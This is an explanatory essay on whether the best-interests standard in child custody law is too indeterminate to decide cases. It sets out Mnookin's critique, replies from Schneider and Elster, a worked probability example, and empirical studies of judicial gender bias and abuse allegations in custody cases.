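# Is "best interests" too indeterminate, and is a harm threshold better?

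## What does the best-interests standard ask, and who applies it?

The best-interests standard requires a decision-maker to choose whatever is best for the particular child. American courts use it to settle custody after divorce, English courts apply it under the name "welfare", and doctors use it when they disagree with a child's parents about treatment. Since the 1970s, legal scholars have argued that judges often have no way to determine what is best for a child, and so decide according to their own preferences. Many critics now prefer a narrower test, under which outsiders may overrule parents only to prevent serious harm.

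People ask what is in a child's best interests in quite different situations, and the question serves a different purpose in each. In one case, a divorcing couple are both competent and affectionate parents, and each wants their seven-year-old to live mainly with them. In another, a social worker visits a flat where a toddler is dirty, underfed and often alone in the evenings, and she wants to move him to a foster home. In a third, the parents of a seriously ill girl turn down the treatment that her doctors advise.

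### Protecting children and settling quarrels

The legal scholar Robert Mnookin (1975), in *Child-Custody Adjudication*, distinguished two functions that courts perform when they decide about children. In child protection, the court enforces minimum standards of care against a parent. In private dispute settlement, the court chooses between private claimants, usually two parents.

The social worker's case is child protection, and the divorce is a private dispute. The refused treatment also belongs with child protection, because an outside body wants the court to hold the girl's parents to a minimum standard and both parents oppose it. The fit is not exact, since Mnookin was writing about custody and the hospital does not want to raise the girl. If her mother sided with the doctors and her father did not, the court would also face a private dispute. Mixed cases are common enough. For example,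 a divorcing father who accuses the mother of violence is asking for both protection and custody.

Almost forty years after his original argument, Mnookin (2014), in *Child Custody Revisited*, still thought it unwise to look for a single set of standards and procedures to govern both private custody disputes and child protection. In a private dispute, the state provides a forum, and the judge's involvement typically ends with the ruling. In child protection, the state involves social workers, a juvenile court and a foster-care system, and it may keep control over the child for years. A loose test therefore gives one judge wide and largely unreviewable discretion in a dispute between parents, while in child protection the danger is that officials will intervene in families without good reason.

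### Whether to step in, and what to choose

Much of the later argument depends on a second distinction, which is independent of Mnookin's. An intervention test determines whether anyone may overrule the caretaker, meaning a parent, guardian or other person entitled to decide for someone who cannot decide alone. A selection test determines which option to choose once an outsider is making the decision.

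For the divorcing couple, only selection is at issue. Both parents have the same legal standing and they want incompatible things, so the judge can't settle the dispute by deferring to "the parents." (Courts do sometimes decline to settle such disputes. In *People ex rel. Sisson v. Sisson*, New York's highest court refused to decide a disagreement over upbringing between parents who were still married, because nothing in it endangered the child.) The social worker must first show that the toddler has to leave home. A foster family might feed him better and read to him more, but that is a reason to choose that family if he must leave, and doesn't show that he must.

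American constitutional law now treats parental unfitness and the child's best interests as separate questions in child protection, as Buss (2014) explains in *An Off-Label Use of Parental Rights?*. In *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972), the state had taken custody of Peter Stanley's children when their mother died, because Illinois law presumed every unmarried father unfit. The Supreme Court ruled that the state needed a finding that Stanley himself was unfit. Later cases, including *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), made clear that a court must find a parent unfit before it considers the child's best interests. Justice Scalia wrote in a 2013 dissent that parents have their rights even when a child would be better off with someone else.

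In *Foster Care*, Mnookin (1973) found that courts at the time usually decided whether to remove a "neglected" child by asking about the child's best interests. They were using a test meant for choosing between placements to decide whether the state should intervene at all. Read literally, this test would let the state take any child for whom it could find a better home, and the children came mostly from poor families. According to Buss, Mnookin proposed that the state should remove a child only in the face of "immediate and substantial danger", and only if it had no reasonable way of protecting the child at home.

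### Rules and standards

Lawyers also sort legal tests by how much they leave to the person applying them. A rule depends on a few facts fixed in advance. A hypothetical rule might give custody to the parent with the higher income. A standard, such as "custody goes where the child will do best," leaves the decision-maker to weigh whatever is relevant. A presumption falls between the two and provides a starting answer that holds unless one side proves enough against it.

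Schneider (1991), in *Discretion, Rules, and Law*, treats rules and discretion as two ends of a continuum and doubts that judges often encounter either in pure form. An old Ohio statute supports this view. It allowed a child of ten or more to choose which divorcing parent to live with, unless the chosen parent was unfit by reason of "moral depravity, habitual drunkenness, or incapacity". The age limit was a firm rule because age is easy to verify, but the exception was less clear-cut. Within about a year, two Ohio appeal courts disagreed over whether the judge had to examine the parents' fitness before the child chose or could do so afterwards, and the legislature then rewrote the provision.

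### From the father's right to the child's welfare

For a long time, courts decided custody on grounds other than the child's best interests. Moskowitz (1978), in *Divorce-Custody Dispositions*, begins with English common law, which gave the father the claim to custody unless he was physically or mentally unfit. Lawyers regarded this claim as the counterpart of his duty to support his children. American courts applied the rule less strictly. Some gave the children to the spouse who was not at fault in the marriage, on the theory that someone who had behaved badly as a spouse would probably behave badly as a parent.

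The welfare test took over gradually in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In *Chapsky v. Wood* (1881), a girl's parents had given her to an aunt in early infancy, and after her mother died, her father sued to get her back. The Supreme Court of Kansas left her with the aunt. It held that a parent's right to custody is not absolute like a property right, and that the paramount question is what will promote the child's welfare. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Finlay v. Finlay* (1925), relying on *parens patriae*, the doctrine that the state may act as a parent towards people who cannot look after themselves.

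Judges soon began to answer the new question by routinely favoring the mother. In 1938 a Missouri court wrote that there was only "a twilight zone between a mother's love and the atmosphere of heaven". California kept a statutory preference for mothers of children "of tender years" until 1970. To overcome such a preference, a father had to show that the mother was unfit. In 1975 Mnookin reported that a formally neutral best-interests standard was rapidly displacing the maternal preference. He attributed this to no-fault divorce, changing ideas about sex roles and the women's movement.

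The phrase "best interests" is older than the neutral standard it now names. Buss distinguishes the best-interests *principle*, which lawmakers follow when they design the law to serve children, from the best-interests *standard*, which a judge applies when she works out what would serve a particular child. A legislature that preferred mothers because it believed small children did better with them was following the principle, however poor its evidence, and it left the judge little to weigh. Once that preference ended, judges had to apply the principle themselves in each case, with no default answer for the many families in which both parents are fit.

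### What the texts require, and of whom

Section 402 of the Uniform Marriage and Divorce Act, a model statute offered to the American states in the early 1970s, is about as plain a version of the standard as one could write: "The court shall determine custody in accordance with the best interest of the child." The judge must consider "all relevant factors", including

- the wishes of the parents and of the child;
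- the child's relationships with the significant people in his or her life;
- the child's adjustment to home, school and community;
- the mental and physical health of everyone involved.

Section 402 attaches no weights to these factors. If a child wants to live with her father but is thriving at the school near her mother, both facts are relevant and neither takes priority. Few states adopted the Act, but Schneider thought its custody provisions fairly reflected standard American law, and Mnookin found in 2014 that best interests was still the dominant test.

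In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Children Act 1989* says that whenever a court decides a question about a child's upbringing, "the child's welfare shall be the court's paramount consideration". For most contested orders, the judge weighs seven factors: the child's wishes and feelings, in the light of age and understanding; the child's physical, emotional and educational needs; the likely effect of a change in circumstances; the child's age, sex, background and other relevant characteristics; any harm the child has suffered or is at risk of suffering; how capable the parents are; and the powers available to the court. Harm becomes a threshold that the state must meet only in section 31, which governs care and supervision orders.

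Section 1 also contains a mild test for intervention, based on the child's interests rather than on harm. Before making any order, a court must be satisfied that the child will do better with the order than without one. Judges who see little difference between the two should therefore make no order.

In 2014 Parliament added a presumption that a parent's involvement in the child's life will further the child's welfare. The court must apply it unless someone shows the contrary, provided the parent can be involved without putting the child at risk of harm. Parliament is now considering a bill to repeal the presumption, which reached its third reading in the House of Commons on 13 October 2026 and still has to go through the House of Lords. According to The Transparency Project's *Repeal of the presumption of parental involvement* (2026), an official report in 2020 had identified the presumption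 as contributing to a "pro-contact culture" and to possibly unsafe arrangements. The history of section 1 follows a wider pattern in custody law, in which lawmakers add a presumption to make an open standard more definite and then lose confidence in the presumption.

Article 3 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child*, adopted in 1989, applies much more widely, to "all actions concerning children" by welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures. But it makes the child's best interests only "a primary consideration", which is weaker than paramountcy because a body may have several primary considerations and must weigh them against each other. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child, in its general comment No. 14 of 2013, reads the article as creating a right, a principle and a rule of procedure. On this reading, a child can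 insist that officials assess her interests and take them into account, whatever they decide.

People other than judges also apply the test. Section 1 of the Adoption and Children Act 2002 requires English adoption agencies, as well as courts, to treat the child's welfare "throughout his life" as paramount, so an agency placing a baby must look many decades ahead. Social workers apply some version of the standard before any case reaches a judge. Hitchings, Fowler and Sharley (2025) point out in *Repealing the presumption of parental involvement in private child care law cases* that most separating parents in England settle living arrangements and contact without going to court. The legal test therefore applies directly to only a minority of them.

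### What indeterminacy means

Critics say the best-interests standard is indeterminate. A legal or moral test is indeterminate if applying it correctly to the available facts does not single out one answer. Indeterminacy is easy to confuse with two more familiar problems.

A legal standard is vague when its words have unclear edges. "Habitual drunkenness" in the old Ohio statute plainly covered a man who was drunk every night but not one who drank at Christmas, and judges would have disagreed about whether the phrase covered cases in between. A legislature can reduce that disagreement with a better definition. Uncertainty about facts is a separate problem. If the judge does not know whether a father leaves his daughter alone at night, a neighbour may know and can testify at a hearing.

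Suppose the judge in the divorce case hears all the relevant evidence and believes every witness. The mother offers a quiet, close, rather sheltered home with cousins next door, and the father offers a livelier city, a stronger school and more freedom. The judge still has to decide whether security matters more than opportunity for this child, and neither section 402 nor the English checklist ranks them. Two careful judges could therefore apply the test without error and send the child to different homes.

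The political scientist Jon Elster, whose argument Schneider summarises, held that a decision problem has a determinate answer only if the decision-maker knows the options, the possible outcomes of each option, and the probability and value of each outcome. He thought that a judge in a custody case knows only the options. The missing probabilities differ from ordinary factual uncertainty because no witness can supply them. They concern how a particular child will turn out in a home where she has not yet grown up. This is why the definition refers to the *available* facts. Mnookin objected to the standard because courts usually lack both the predictions and an agreed set of values.

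Mnookin allows that some custody cases are easy. If one home exposes the child to a substantial and immediate risk of serious harm and the other does not, the best-interests standard gives a single answer without a long-range forecast. The harm threshold, the main rival to the standard, starts from cases of that sort. It is an intervention test, under which outsiders may overrule a caretaker only when the caretaker's choice risks serious harm. A choice that carries no such risk stands, even if another would have been better for the child.

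## Why do critics say that "best interests" cannot decide cases?

Mnookin began his 1975 argument by using decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, to describe what a judge would have to do to apply the best-interests standard properly. The judge lists the homes open to the child. For each home, she works out how the child's life might go and how likely each outcome is. She then puts a value on each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each home and chooses the home with the highest total.

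Mnookin wrote in 2014 that he had never thought judges actually decide this way. He wanted to show what the standard demands of a judge who takes it literally: a lot of information about the family, an ability to predict, and some source for the values. He thought courts lack what they need in most custody cases.

### Predicting how a child will turn out

The most ordinary problem is a lack of information. Mnookin wrote that a judge often doesn't know "even the most rudimentary aspects of a child's life" with the parents. Mary Ann Glendon, another critic Schneider surveys, pointed out that the judge has to compare a mother and a father as carers just when separation and divorce proceedings are most likely to have distorted the family's relations. A girl who clings to her father in the month he moves out may be deeply attached to him or only briefly frightened. Children also can't direct the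 lawsuit, so the judge hears about them mainly from adults.

Even with full information about the family, a judge would still need a theory to predict how the child will develop. Mnookin found many competing theories of human behavior, based on radically different ideas of human nature, and no agreement that any of them was correct. He concluded that in most custody cases, psychology could not confidently predict the long-term effects of choosing one placement over another. He cited a 1958 lecture in which the psychoanalyst Anna Freud conceded that such theories cannot reliably predict what will happen to a particular child.

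Research on groups of children doesn't remove the difficulty. Even if a large study found that children do somewhat better, on average, with the parent who keeps stricter routines, the judge would not know whether this girl would do better with that parent.

Courts often ask psychologists for help, and some critics think this makes the problem worse. Elizabeth Scott and Robert Emery, summarizing their argument in Law and Contemporary Problems' *Abstracts and Papers*, say that judges and policymakers wrongly believe mental-health experts can weigh the parents' competing claims. Experts then give courts advice that their science doesn't support, and their involvement hides how little the standard helps to decide cases.

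After Mr. Painter's wife and daughter died in a car accident, he asked his in-laws to look after his son. They refused to give the boy back when he asked, and in *Painter v. Bannister* (1966) the Iowa Supreme Court reversed an order returning him to his father. Critics often cite the case as an example of judges imposing their own tastes. Schneider thinks the court was deferring to a psychologist's "astonishingly confident" testimony, which the father had called no expert to contradict. On either reading, the court kept the boy from his father based on a forecast that Mnookin believed nobody could make.

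### Deciding what counts as a good life

Even with perfect forecasts, the judge would have to decide whether to put the child's happiness now ahead of her prospects at thirty, and whether a happy child is better off than a virtuous one. The custody statutes don't rank these values, and Mnookin argued that American society had no clear consensus on them for a judge to rely on.

The law normally avoids this problem by letting parents decide what is good for their children. It can't do that in a custody dispute, because the parents disagree. David Chambers, a family-law scholar whose work Schneider summarises, wrote that "best interests" has no objective content, unlike distance or mass. He doubted that the state could define it in a way that did more than repeat the preferences of the majority or of the judge.

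Chambers preferred to compare placements from the child's point of view. If a child can say what she wants, the judge should take her view as a basis for the decision. If she can't, the judge should choose the placement that most children in a similar position experience more positively, both at the time and in hindsight. A judge can at least understand this question. But Chambers accepted that the judge might lack the information to answer it, and might still find neither parent the better choice.

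Another possibility is to keep as many ways of life open to the child as possible, without ranking them. Elster (1987), in *Solomonic Judgments*, was most attracted to this idea. On this view, a child should reach adulthood with the widest range of potential and the autonomy to choose what to develop. He thought it could rule out some parents as unfit but would usually not favor one fit parent over another. In the example of the divorcing couple, the city keeps open careers that the country town might close off, but growing up among cousins keeps open a kind of family life that the child could not easily recover later.

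### A worked example

A small calculation shows how uncertain values and uncertain forecasts can each change the result. In this example, only three outcomes matter, and the judge has a probability for each outcome in each home. Thriving is worth 10, struggling is worth 0, and doing adequately is worth *u*, a number between 0 and 10.

| Outcome | Value | Chance with parent A | Chance with parent B |
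|---|---|---|---|
| The child thrives | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The child does adequately | *u* | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The child struggles | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Parent A's score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3*u*, or 5 + 0.3*u*. Parent B's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.5*u*, or 4 + 0.5*u*. A is better only if 5 + 0.3*u* > 4 + 0.5*u*, which means *u* must be below 5.

Parent A offers a better chance of a very good result than Parent B, but also a greater risk of a bad one. A judge who values an ordinary, adequate life at 4 will choose A, by 6.2 to 6.0, while a colleague who values it at 6 will choose B, by 7.0 to 6.8. They agree about every fact and probability, and neither has made an error. Further evidence about the family wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it is about how good an adequate life is.

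If they settle that disagreement and both use 4, the answer depends on the forecast. If parent A's chance of producing a thriving child is 0.45, and the other five percentage points move to "does adequately", A's score falls to 5.9 and B wins. Any shift of more than about three and a third points changes the winner. If psychology cannot support confident forecasts for individual children, no expert can tell a 50 percent chance from a 45 percent chance. Robert Burt, another of the critics in Schneider's survey, compared the choice between two such parents to choosing between Tweedledee and Tweedledum.

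On these numbers, some uncertainties are also more serious than others. When both judges use 4, choosing the wrong home leaves the child worse off by an expected 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, which is very little. Disagreement about values can do more harm. If an adequate life is worth almost as much as a thriving one, B is better by nearly a full point, but a judge who prizes excellence will still choose A.

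### What happens when the test gives no answer

The judge has to rule anyway, and Mnookin argued that she will then rely on predictions and preferences that she doesn't state and may not be aware of. The judge who chose A can write that A offers the child more without disclosing that she values an adequate life at 4, so nobody gets the chance to challenge that value judgment. The cases that worried Mnookin included ones about extramarital sex, lesbian mothers, unconventional beliefs and dirty houses.

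Similar families can therefore get different results. Mnookin thought this breached the basic principle that courts should decide like cases alike. Appeals do little to correct it, because an appeal court can easily see that a trial judge has misread a statute but will struggle to find an error in her overall impression of two parents it has never met.

He also thought that the standard requires courts to do unfamiliar work. Judges mostly establish what somebody did in the past, but in a custody case they assess what sort of people the parents are and how their relationships will develop. Earlier decisions offer limited guidance because they concern different people. How the child fares may even depend on how the losing parent reacts. For example, a child's prospects in her mother's home differ depending on whether her father, having lost custody, visits every weekend or disappears.

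Almost forty years later, Mnookin stood by all of this, and none of the contributors to a symposium on his article disputed his claims about prediction and values. He also drew on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The standard requires a slow, deliberate calculation, but because a judge can't complete it, the standard encourages her to rely on intuition instead. An Iowa appeal court acknowledged in 2010 that trial judges often leave a custody hearing with a "gut feeling" that they find difficult to explain.

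Legislators had meanwhile tried to guide judges by listing factors to consider. Katharine Bartlett, one of the symposium's organizers, found that the lists covered everything that could bear on a child's welfare and that most items were themselves open-ended. In *Who Knows What Is Best for Children?* (2014), Kimberly Emery and Robert Emery thought the changing statutory definitions mainly reflected the conflict between fathers' and mothers' advocates.

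Part of Mnookin's reassessment weakens the practical case for replacing best interests. He said that as a legislator he would vote for a more definite test based on how the parents had shared childcare before they separated. But he doubted that this would change the overall pattern of custody much, since mothers would still have the larger share of the care in most families. If he was right, the harm from indeterminacy is mostly unfair treatment of individual litigants and the cost of the process. It would not follow that the standard sends large numbers of children to the wrong home.

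### Why some cases are easy

Mnookin makes an exception for easy cases, in which only one home carries an immediate risk of serious harm. The judge does not need a long-term forecast in these cases because the risk is immediate. Nor does the judge have to decide what the best life for a child is, because people who disagree about that largely agree about what is very bad for a child.

The worked example shows this if parent B's 0.1 chance that the child struggles becomes a 0.1 chance of a grave injury, valued at −100. B's score is then 0.5*u* − 6, which is never higher than −1, while A's is never lower than 5. A wins however the judge values an adequate life, even if the true risk of injury is half the estimate.

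Under this exception, Mnookin wrote, a case is easy only if exactly one claimant both knows the child well and does not endanger the child. Many neglect cases fail that test. The toddler in the social worker's case is in a poor home, but a foster family would be strangers to him, and moving him carries serious risks. Finding that a child is in some danger at home doesn't make the decision easy if the alternative is dangerous too.

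Buss adds that much of Mnookin's criticism applies to any case-by-case custody hearing, whatever test the judge uses. A judge who has to decide whether removing a child is "necessary" or "reasonable" must also make predictions, and may also apply middle-class ideas about child-rearing. A new test therefore helps only if it depends on something that people can foresee and agree on.

### The harm done by the inquiry

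Mnookin's argument leaves open the possibility that a judge could do slightly better than chance. Elster argued that even then, the attempt itself harms the child. Because the best-interests standard depends on fine comparisons, both parents can believe they might win, so more of them contest custody. Their cases also take longer, since the court has to do more than decide whether one of them is unfit. The benefits of choosing the better home are conjectural and far in the future, whereas he thought the pain and damage of a custody battle were certain and immediate.

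He tested the argument on an automatic preference for mothers, which sorts children into three groups:

- Children who would be better off with their mother go to her, without a fight.
- Some children would be better off with their father, but only by a margin smaller than the harm of litigation. They also gain from the preference.
- The remaining children would be so much better off with their father that a trial would have been worth its cost. Only they lose.

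Elster implied that the losing group would be small. In the worked example, at *u* = 4, a child whom a rule sends to parent B loses 0.2 by not living with A. If a contested trial would cost her more than that, she is better off going to B at once. A trial also has a price for all the children whom the rule would have placed correctly anyway. The gains to the few have to cover the losses of everyone who goes through the process. (This reasoning doesn't depend on preferring mothers, and Elster (1989) saw a long-term case for tossing a coin.)

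Psychological research gives the argument some support. According to an article in Scientific American, the amount of parental conflict children experience during and after a separation strongly influences how much psychological trouble they have. The editorial *A Cogent Case for a New Child Custody Standard* reports the view of Emery, Randy Otto and William O'Donohue that adversarial litigation seriously worsens that conflict. But parents who end up in court were often fighting already, so some of the harm would happen under any rule. And a preference that a father can defeat by proving the mother unfit gives him a reason to attack her character, which is unlikely to reduce the conflict.

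Elster accepted that a best-interests inquiry would be justified if courts could often say, with high probability, that the benefit of one home over the other would far exceed the harm done by the litigation. He thought they rarely could. He therefore concluded only that, when both parents are fit, the child's best interests usually don't determine who should have custody.

### The case for leaving it to the judge

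Schneider agreed with the critics that judges have a great deal of discretion in custody cases, but he denied that rules would clearly do better. Family disputes are complicated and emotional, and no two families are alike. This makes it hard for a judge to find the right answer, and also hard for a legislature to write a rule that produces the right answer for thousands of families it will never see. Legislators also can't write a rule that achieves what is best for children if nobody knows what that is.

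This is a strong reply to anyone who expects rules to place children more accurately. Buss notes that Mnookin himself conceded that he knew of no good categorical rule for choosing between two parents who each have an established relationship with the child. The reply is weaker against Elster, who wanted rules mainly to spare children a custody fight.

Discretion also allows judges to learn. A judge who keeps giving custody to alcoholic parents, and keeps seeing those families back in court with new problems, will probably stop. Over time, Schneider hoped, recurring kinds of cases would emerge and courts and legislatures could write rules for them, leaving discretion for the rest. He called this a common law for custody. The judges themselves certainly wanted the freedom. In a 1983 study by Pearson and Ring they unanimously called discretion imperative, and one remarked that with defined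 guidelines "you could use a computer". (Schneider admits that courts can't be the only judges of their own case.)

He also thought Mnookin had exaggerated how unusual custody cases are. A judge who sentences a criminal considers the whole person. In a nuisance case, such as a quarrel between a cement works and its neighbors, the judge has to predict how each remedy would work and weigh social harms against benefits. School desegregation cases required courts to supervise complicated relationships for years. These comparisons show that the legal system tolerates a good deal of prediction and weighing, but not that judges do it well.

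#### How the range narrows

In practice, a custody judge is less free than the words of the standard suggest. Newman (2003), in *Defining 'Best Interest'*, grants that the words "lack all content" but says that courts have developed criteria that give them meaning and "a modest degree of predictability". Schneider describes other constraints. Judges share a legal training, hear criticism from colleagues and the local bar, and can be reversed on appeal. Having to write down their reasons also makes it harder for them to overlook their own mistakes. The standard itself also excludes some decisions. A judge may not award custody to console the lonelier parent, and she could not sensibly read the standard as letting her choose a parent who habitually beat the child over one who didn't.

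Schneider also listed principles that he believed most Americans shared, including that children need stability, especially with the person who has mainly cared for them, that they should see as much as possible of both parents, and that siblings should stay together. These principles can settle a case that seems open at first. Suppose the mother in the quiet home has done most of the daily care, and an older brother has already chosen to stay with her. Stability and keeping the siblings together both favor her, and most judges would reach the same decision. If the brother has instead moved to the city with his father, the two principles conflict, and no list settles which should prevail. Factor lists and precedent help most when the considerations favor the same parent.

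Shared opinion can also change. Schneider's 1991 list included the principle that very young children should ordinarily be with their mothers, a presumption the law had already formally rejected.

#### Private preferences and unequal results

Schneider thinks the fear that judges will follow their own prejudices needs evidence, and he found a counterexample in Mnookin's own research. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Bellotti v. Baird* (1979), a girl in Massachusetts who wanted an abortion without her parents' consent could ask a judge to find that she was mature enough to decide, or that an abortion was in her best interests. Many of the judges were Catholic men who presumably opposed abortion, but they almost never refused. This suggests that judges can put their personal convictions aside. It is weaker evidence about custody, where no answer is equally obvious and the judge has to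 disappoint one of two parents.

Schneider added that some of the attitudes Mnookin disliked were widespread at the time. A legislature might have written them into a rule that every judge had to follow, whereas under a standard at least some judges could reject them. He thought the simplest remedy was to forbid particular considerations and leave the rest of the standard alone. The Supreme Court did this in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), when it held that a court could not count a parent's interracial marriage in deciding custody. Such bans work only for prejudices that somebody has already identified, so they don't stop a judge from unknowingly preferring an ambitious childhood to a contented one.

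He also wasn't much troubled by unequal treatment, because the purpose of the standard is to do the best for each child. If one judge sends a child to the steadier parent and another sends a similar child to the more exciting one, both have made a reasonable choice, and it's hard to say that either child has suffered an injustice. That is a fair answer for the children, but it is much less convincing for a mother who loses custody of her daughter when another judge would have granted it.

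Vagueness may even be kind to the losing parent, who doesn't have to read a detailed list of his failings. But Schneider recognized that a parent may want, and deserve, a full explanation of such a decision. Asking judges for one is also among the best ways to control their discretion.

#### Indeterminate only in close cases

Schneider believed that many custody cases, perhaps most, are predictable to lawyers who regularly appear before the same court. This can be reconciled with Mnookin's view that the standard is usually indeterminate. When the answer is obvious, the parent who expects to lose has little reason to go to trial, so the cases that reach judgment are likely to be unusually close. The standard could therefore give a clear answer for most separating families and still fail in many litigated cases.

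A test can be indeterminate even when its results are predictable. In 1938 a Missouri lawyer could have predicted most custody decisions about young children, because judges firmly believed that a mother's love was superior. Those predictions would have been accurate even if the judges were wrong about what was best for the children.

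## Do decision-makers treat like cases alike?

Mnookin predicted that judges applying the best-interests standard would decide similar cases differently, and Schneider replied that such criticisms needed evidence. The simplest way to get evidence is to give the same written case to many judges. If they disagree, differences in the facts can't be the reason. A researcher can also change one detail, such as whether the parent making a request is the mother or the father, and count how many answers change. The drawback is that the judges read a page of text instead of hearing a trial.

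Real cases can serve the same purpose if a court assigns them to its judges at random. Over several hundred cases, each judge should then see much the same mix of families. If one judge gives fathers custody twice as often as another, the difference very probably comes from the judges. Economists have compared child-protection investigators in this way. Without random assignment, researchers can still compare outcomes for mothers and fathers, or for urban and rural courts, but the families may differ in ways that don't appear in the records.

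These methods can detect inconsistency and bias, and either can occur without the other. Judges who always chose the mother, for example, would be biased but would agree with each other perfectly. Inconsistency is the more direct evidence of indeterminacy. Bias may show what judges fall back on when the standard gives no answer, but a biased judge may also be ignoring an answer that the standard does give.

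### One case, many judges

In *Benevolent Sexism in Judges*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2021) asked 355 judges in the United States and Canada whether a divorced parent could move away with a six-year-old girl and her four-year-old brother. The parent, an out-of-work geologist who looked after the children at home, had a lucrative job offer from a mining company about 200 miles away. The other parent, a lawyer, had the children three weekends out of four and opposed the move. Half of the judges read that the geologist was the mother, and the other half read that it was the father. In the American version, judges read that they could allow the move if it was consistent with the children's best interests.

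| Judges | Let the mother move | Let the father move |
|---|---|---|
| Denver conference, mostly generalists | 72% | 47% |
| Canadian conferences, mostly generalists | 65% | 51% |
| Austin conference, family specialists | 43% | 43% |
| New York conference, family specialists | 19% | 16% |
| All judges | 56% | 42% |

Almost all of the gap between mothers and fathers came from the generalists, who hear many kinds of case. Overall, they let 70 percent of mothers and 48 percent of fathers move, while the specialists let 30 percent and 26 percent move. These results are too uncertain to show that working in a family court cures the bias. Only 107 specialists took part, and although the generalists' gap was 18 percentage points wider, the margin of error on that difference is about 21 points either way, by a rough calculation.

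Gender also accounts for only a small part of the disagreement. Among the judges who read about the mother, 56 percent said yes and 44 percent said no. Two of them picked at random would disagree 49 percent of the time (2 × 0.56 × 0.44), compared with 50 percent if they had all tossed coins. The judges came from different courts, and some groups agreed more among themselves. Two of the New York judges, for example, would have disagreed about the mother only 31 percent of the time.

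This is close to what Mnookin feared. But relocation cases are especially hard, and New York's highest court has counted them among the "knottiest and most disturbing problems" in family law. The experiment shows that the standard didn't settle this dispute, but we can't tell from it how many others are like it.

Andrea Miller, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, tested judges on a more ordinary question, how to divide a child's time between two parents. In her experiment, described in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Judges as susceptible to gender bias as laypeople*, 372 trial judges from one state read a case that varied only in the race and gender of the people involved. On average, the judges gave the mother about half a day a week more than the father, or nearly a month over a year. Among laypeople, the difference was 0.15 of a day a week. Judges who more strongly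 supported traditional gender roles gave the mother more time.

According to the psychologists' society SPSP, only 3 percent of Miller's judges gave the father more time than the mother. If the judges had merely been unsure, about as many should have leaned towards the father as towards the mother. *Gender Stereotypes Underlie Child Custody Decisions*, by Esteves, Costa and colleagues, reports that people in Argentina, Brazil and the United States also gave good mothers more custody than good fathers in closely matched stories.

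In Miller's study, judges with more expertise in family law tended to be more biased, which seems to contradict the relocation experiment. This may be because the two studies asked judges different questions. An experienced judge knows that mothers usually get most of the parenting time after a divorce, and may follow that pattern out of habit. Rachlinski and Wistrich chose relocation partly because judges would have no such habit to follow.

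These numbers are not a reliable guide to hospital decisions. A doctor who asks what is best for a sick child is seldom choosing between two fit carers, and may know how other patients with the same illness have fared. But she still has to decide how much pain or disability a longer life is worth, so it would be informative to run the same kind of test by giving one patient's file to several ethics committees and counting how often they disagree.

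### Reasons and records

Researchers have also studied how judges explain their decisions. In interviews for *Judging the Best Interests of the Child*, some judges described their custody decisions in terms of traditional differences between women and men, although the law they applied was gender-neutral. Scimex's *AI reveals gender bias in family courts* reports on a computer analysis of Australian parenting judgments, in which judges praised fathers for even a limited part in childcare but expected childcare of mothers. Charlow (1987), in *Awarding Custody*, cited a Kentucky study in which judges usually focused on the parents' interests rather than the child's.

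A judge can praise a father warmly and still give custody to the mother, so these findings need to be compared with outcomes, which are also hard to interpret. In 108 relocation cases in British Columbia, courts allowed 59 percent of mothers and 38 percent of fathers to move. That gap resembles the experimental result, but mothers had made 93 percent of the requests, so the fathers' figure is based on only about eight cases. In an American study of published opinions, courts refused women's requests 48 percent of the time and men's 51 percent.

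In China, the same legal principle seems to favor mothers in some courts and fathers in others. *Gender bias in child custody judgments* found that mothers had a clear advantage in disputes over daughters and a smaller one over sons, but that rural courts put mothers at a disadvantage overall. Parents' requests may partly explain this, since rural fathers pressed harder for custody of sons than of daughters. However, *Quantitative Patterns in Child Custody Determinations* points out that Chinese litigants sometimes amend, negotiate or concede their claims, and that the written decisions often don't show it.

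### When parents accuse each other

The fiercest argument about outcomes concerns allegations of abuse. Typically, a mother says that the father has abused her or the child, and he responds that she is turning the child against him, which is called parental alienation. *Child Custody Outcomes in Cases Involving Parental Alienation and Abuse Allegations* (Meier, Dickson and colleagues, 2019) used published decisions to study how American courts respond. The researchers began with more than 15,000 possible cases, kept 4,338 from 2005 to 2014, and recorded 45 items about each one, according to George Washington University's *Draft Summary Overview of Family Court Outcomes Study* (2021).

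In 1,946 of these cases, a mother alleged abuse and the father made no claim of alienation. Courts believed 41 percent of these mothers. They believed 45 percent of those who alleged only violence against a partner, 27 percent of those who alleged physical abuse of a child and 15 percent of those who alleged sexual abuse of a child. Among mothers who had the children when the case began, 26 percent lost custody to the father. Even when the court accepted that the father had been abusive, 14 percent lost custody. Courts believed mothers even less often when the father did claim alienation.

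In *Allegations of Family Violence in Court*, Harman and Lorandos (2020) set out to test these findings using 967 reports of appeals in which a parent had alleged alienation or a court had found it. Nineteen research assistants coded the reports without knowing the hypotheses. Harman and Lorandos concluded that their results "disconfirmed" nearly all of the findings they tested. In their main comparison, the odds of losing custody were 1.73 times as high for fathers as for mothers.

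In *The trouble with Harman and Lorandos's attempted refutation*, Meier, Dickson and colleagues (2022) then examined the data their critics had posted online. Harman and Lorandos had miscoded 140 of 767 cases, more often with fathers than with mothers. They had noticed the error, posted corrected analyses and written that the results were similar and often stronger. But in those analyses the ratio fell from 1.73 to 1.55 and was no longer statistically significant. Four other results that suggested a bias against fathers also lost significance. Two gender differences remained significant, both against mothers. Mothers accused of alienation were more likely to lose their cases than accused fathers were, and courts were less likely to believe mothers' allegations of abuse than fathers'.

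If this account of the posted data is right, it seriously weakens the rival study. It doesn't establish that courts treat mothers and fathers alike on custody, since 1.55 only narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance. It also doesn't remove the limits of Meier's own data. Appeals made up 84 percent of her team's cases, and parents who lose custody are over-represented among appeals, so 26 percent is probably too high for mothers who allege abuse in general. Comparisons with fathers are also weak, because few fathers had the children at the start.

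Neither side could check whether the abuse had happened. Meier's team cites earlier research in which 50 to 72 percent of child sexual abuse claims were likely valid, far more than the 15 percent that courts believed. If the published cases resemble those in that research, judges are rejecting many true claims. But a true claim can lack proof, and parents may be more likely to litigate doubtful claims to the end.

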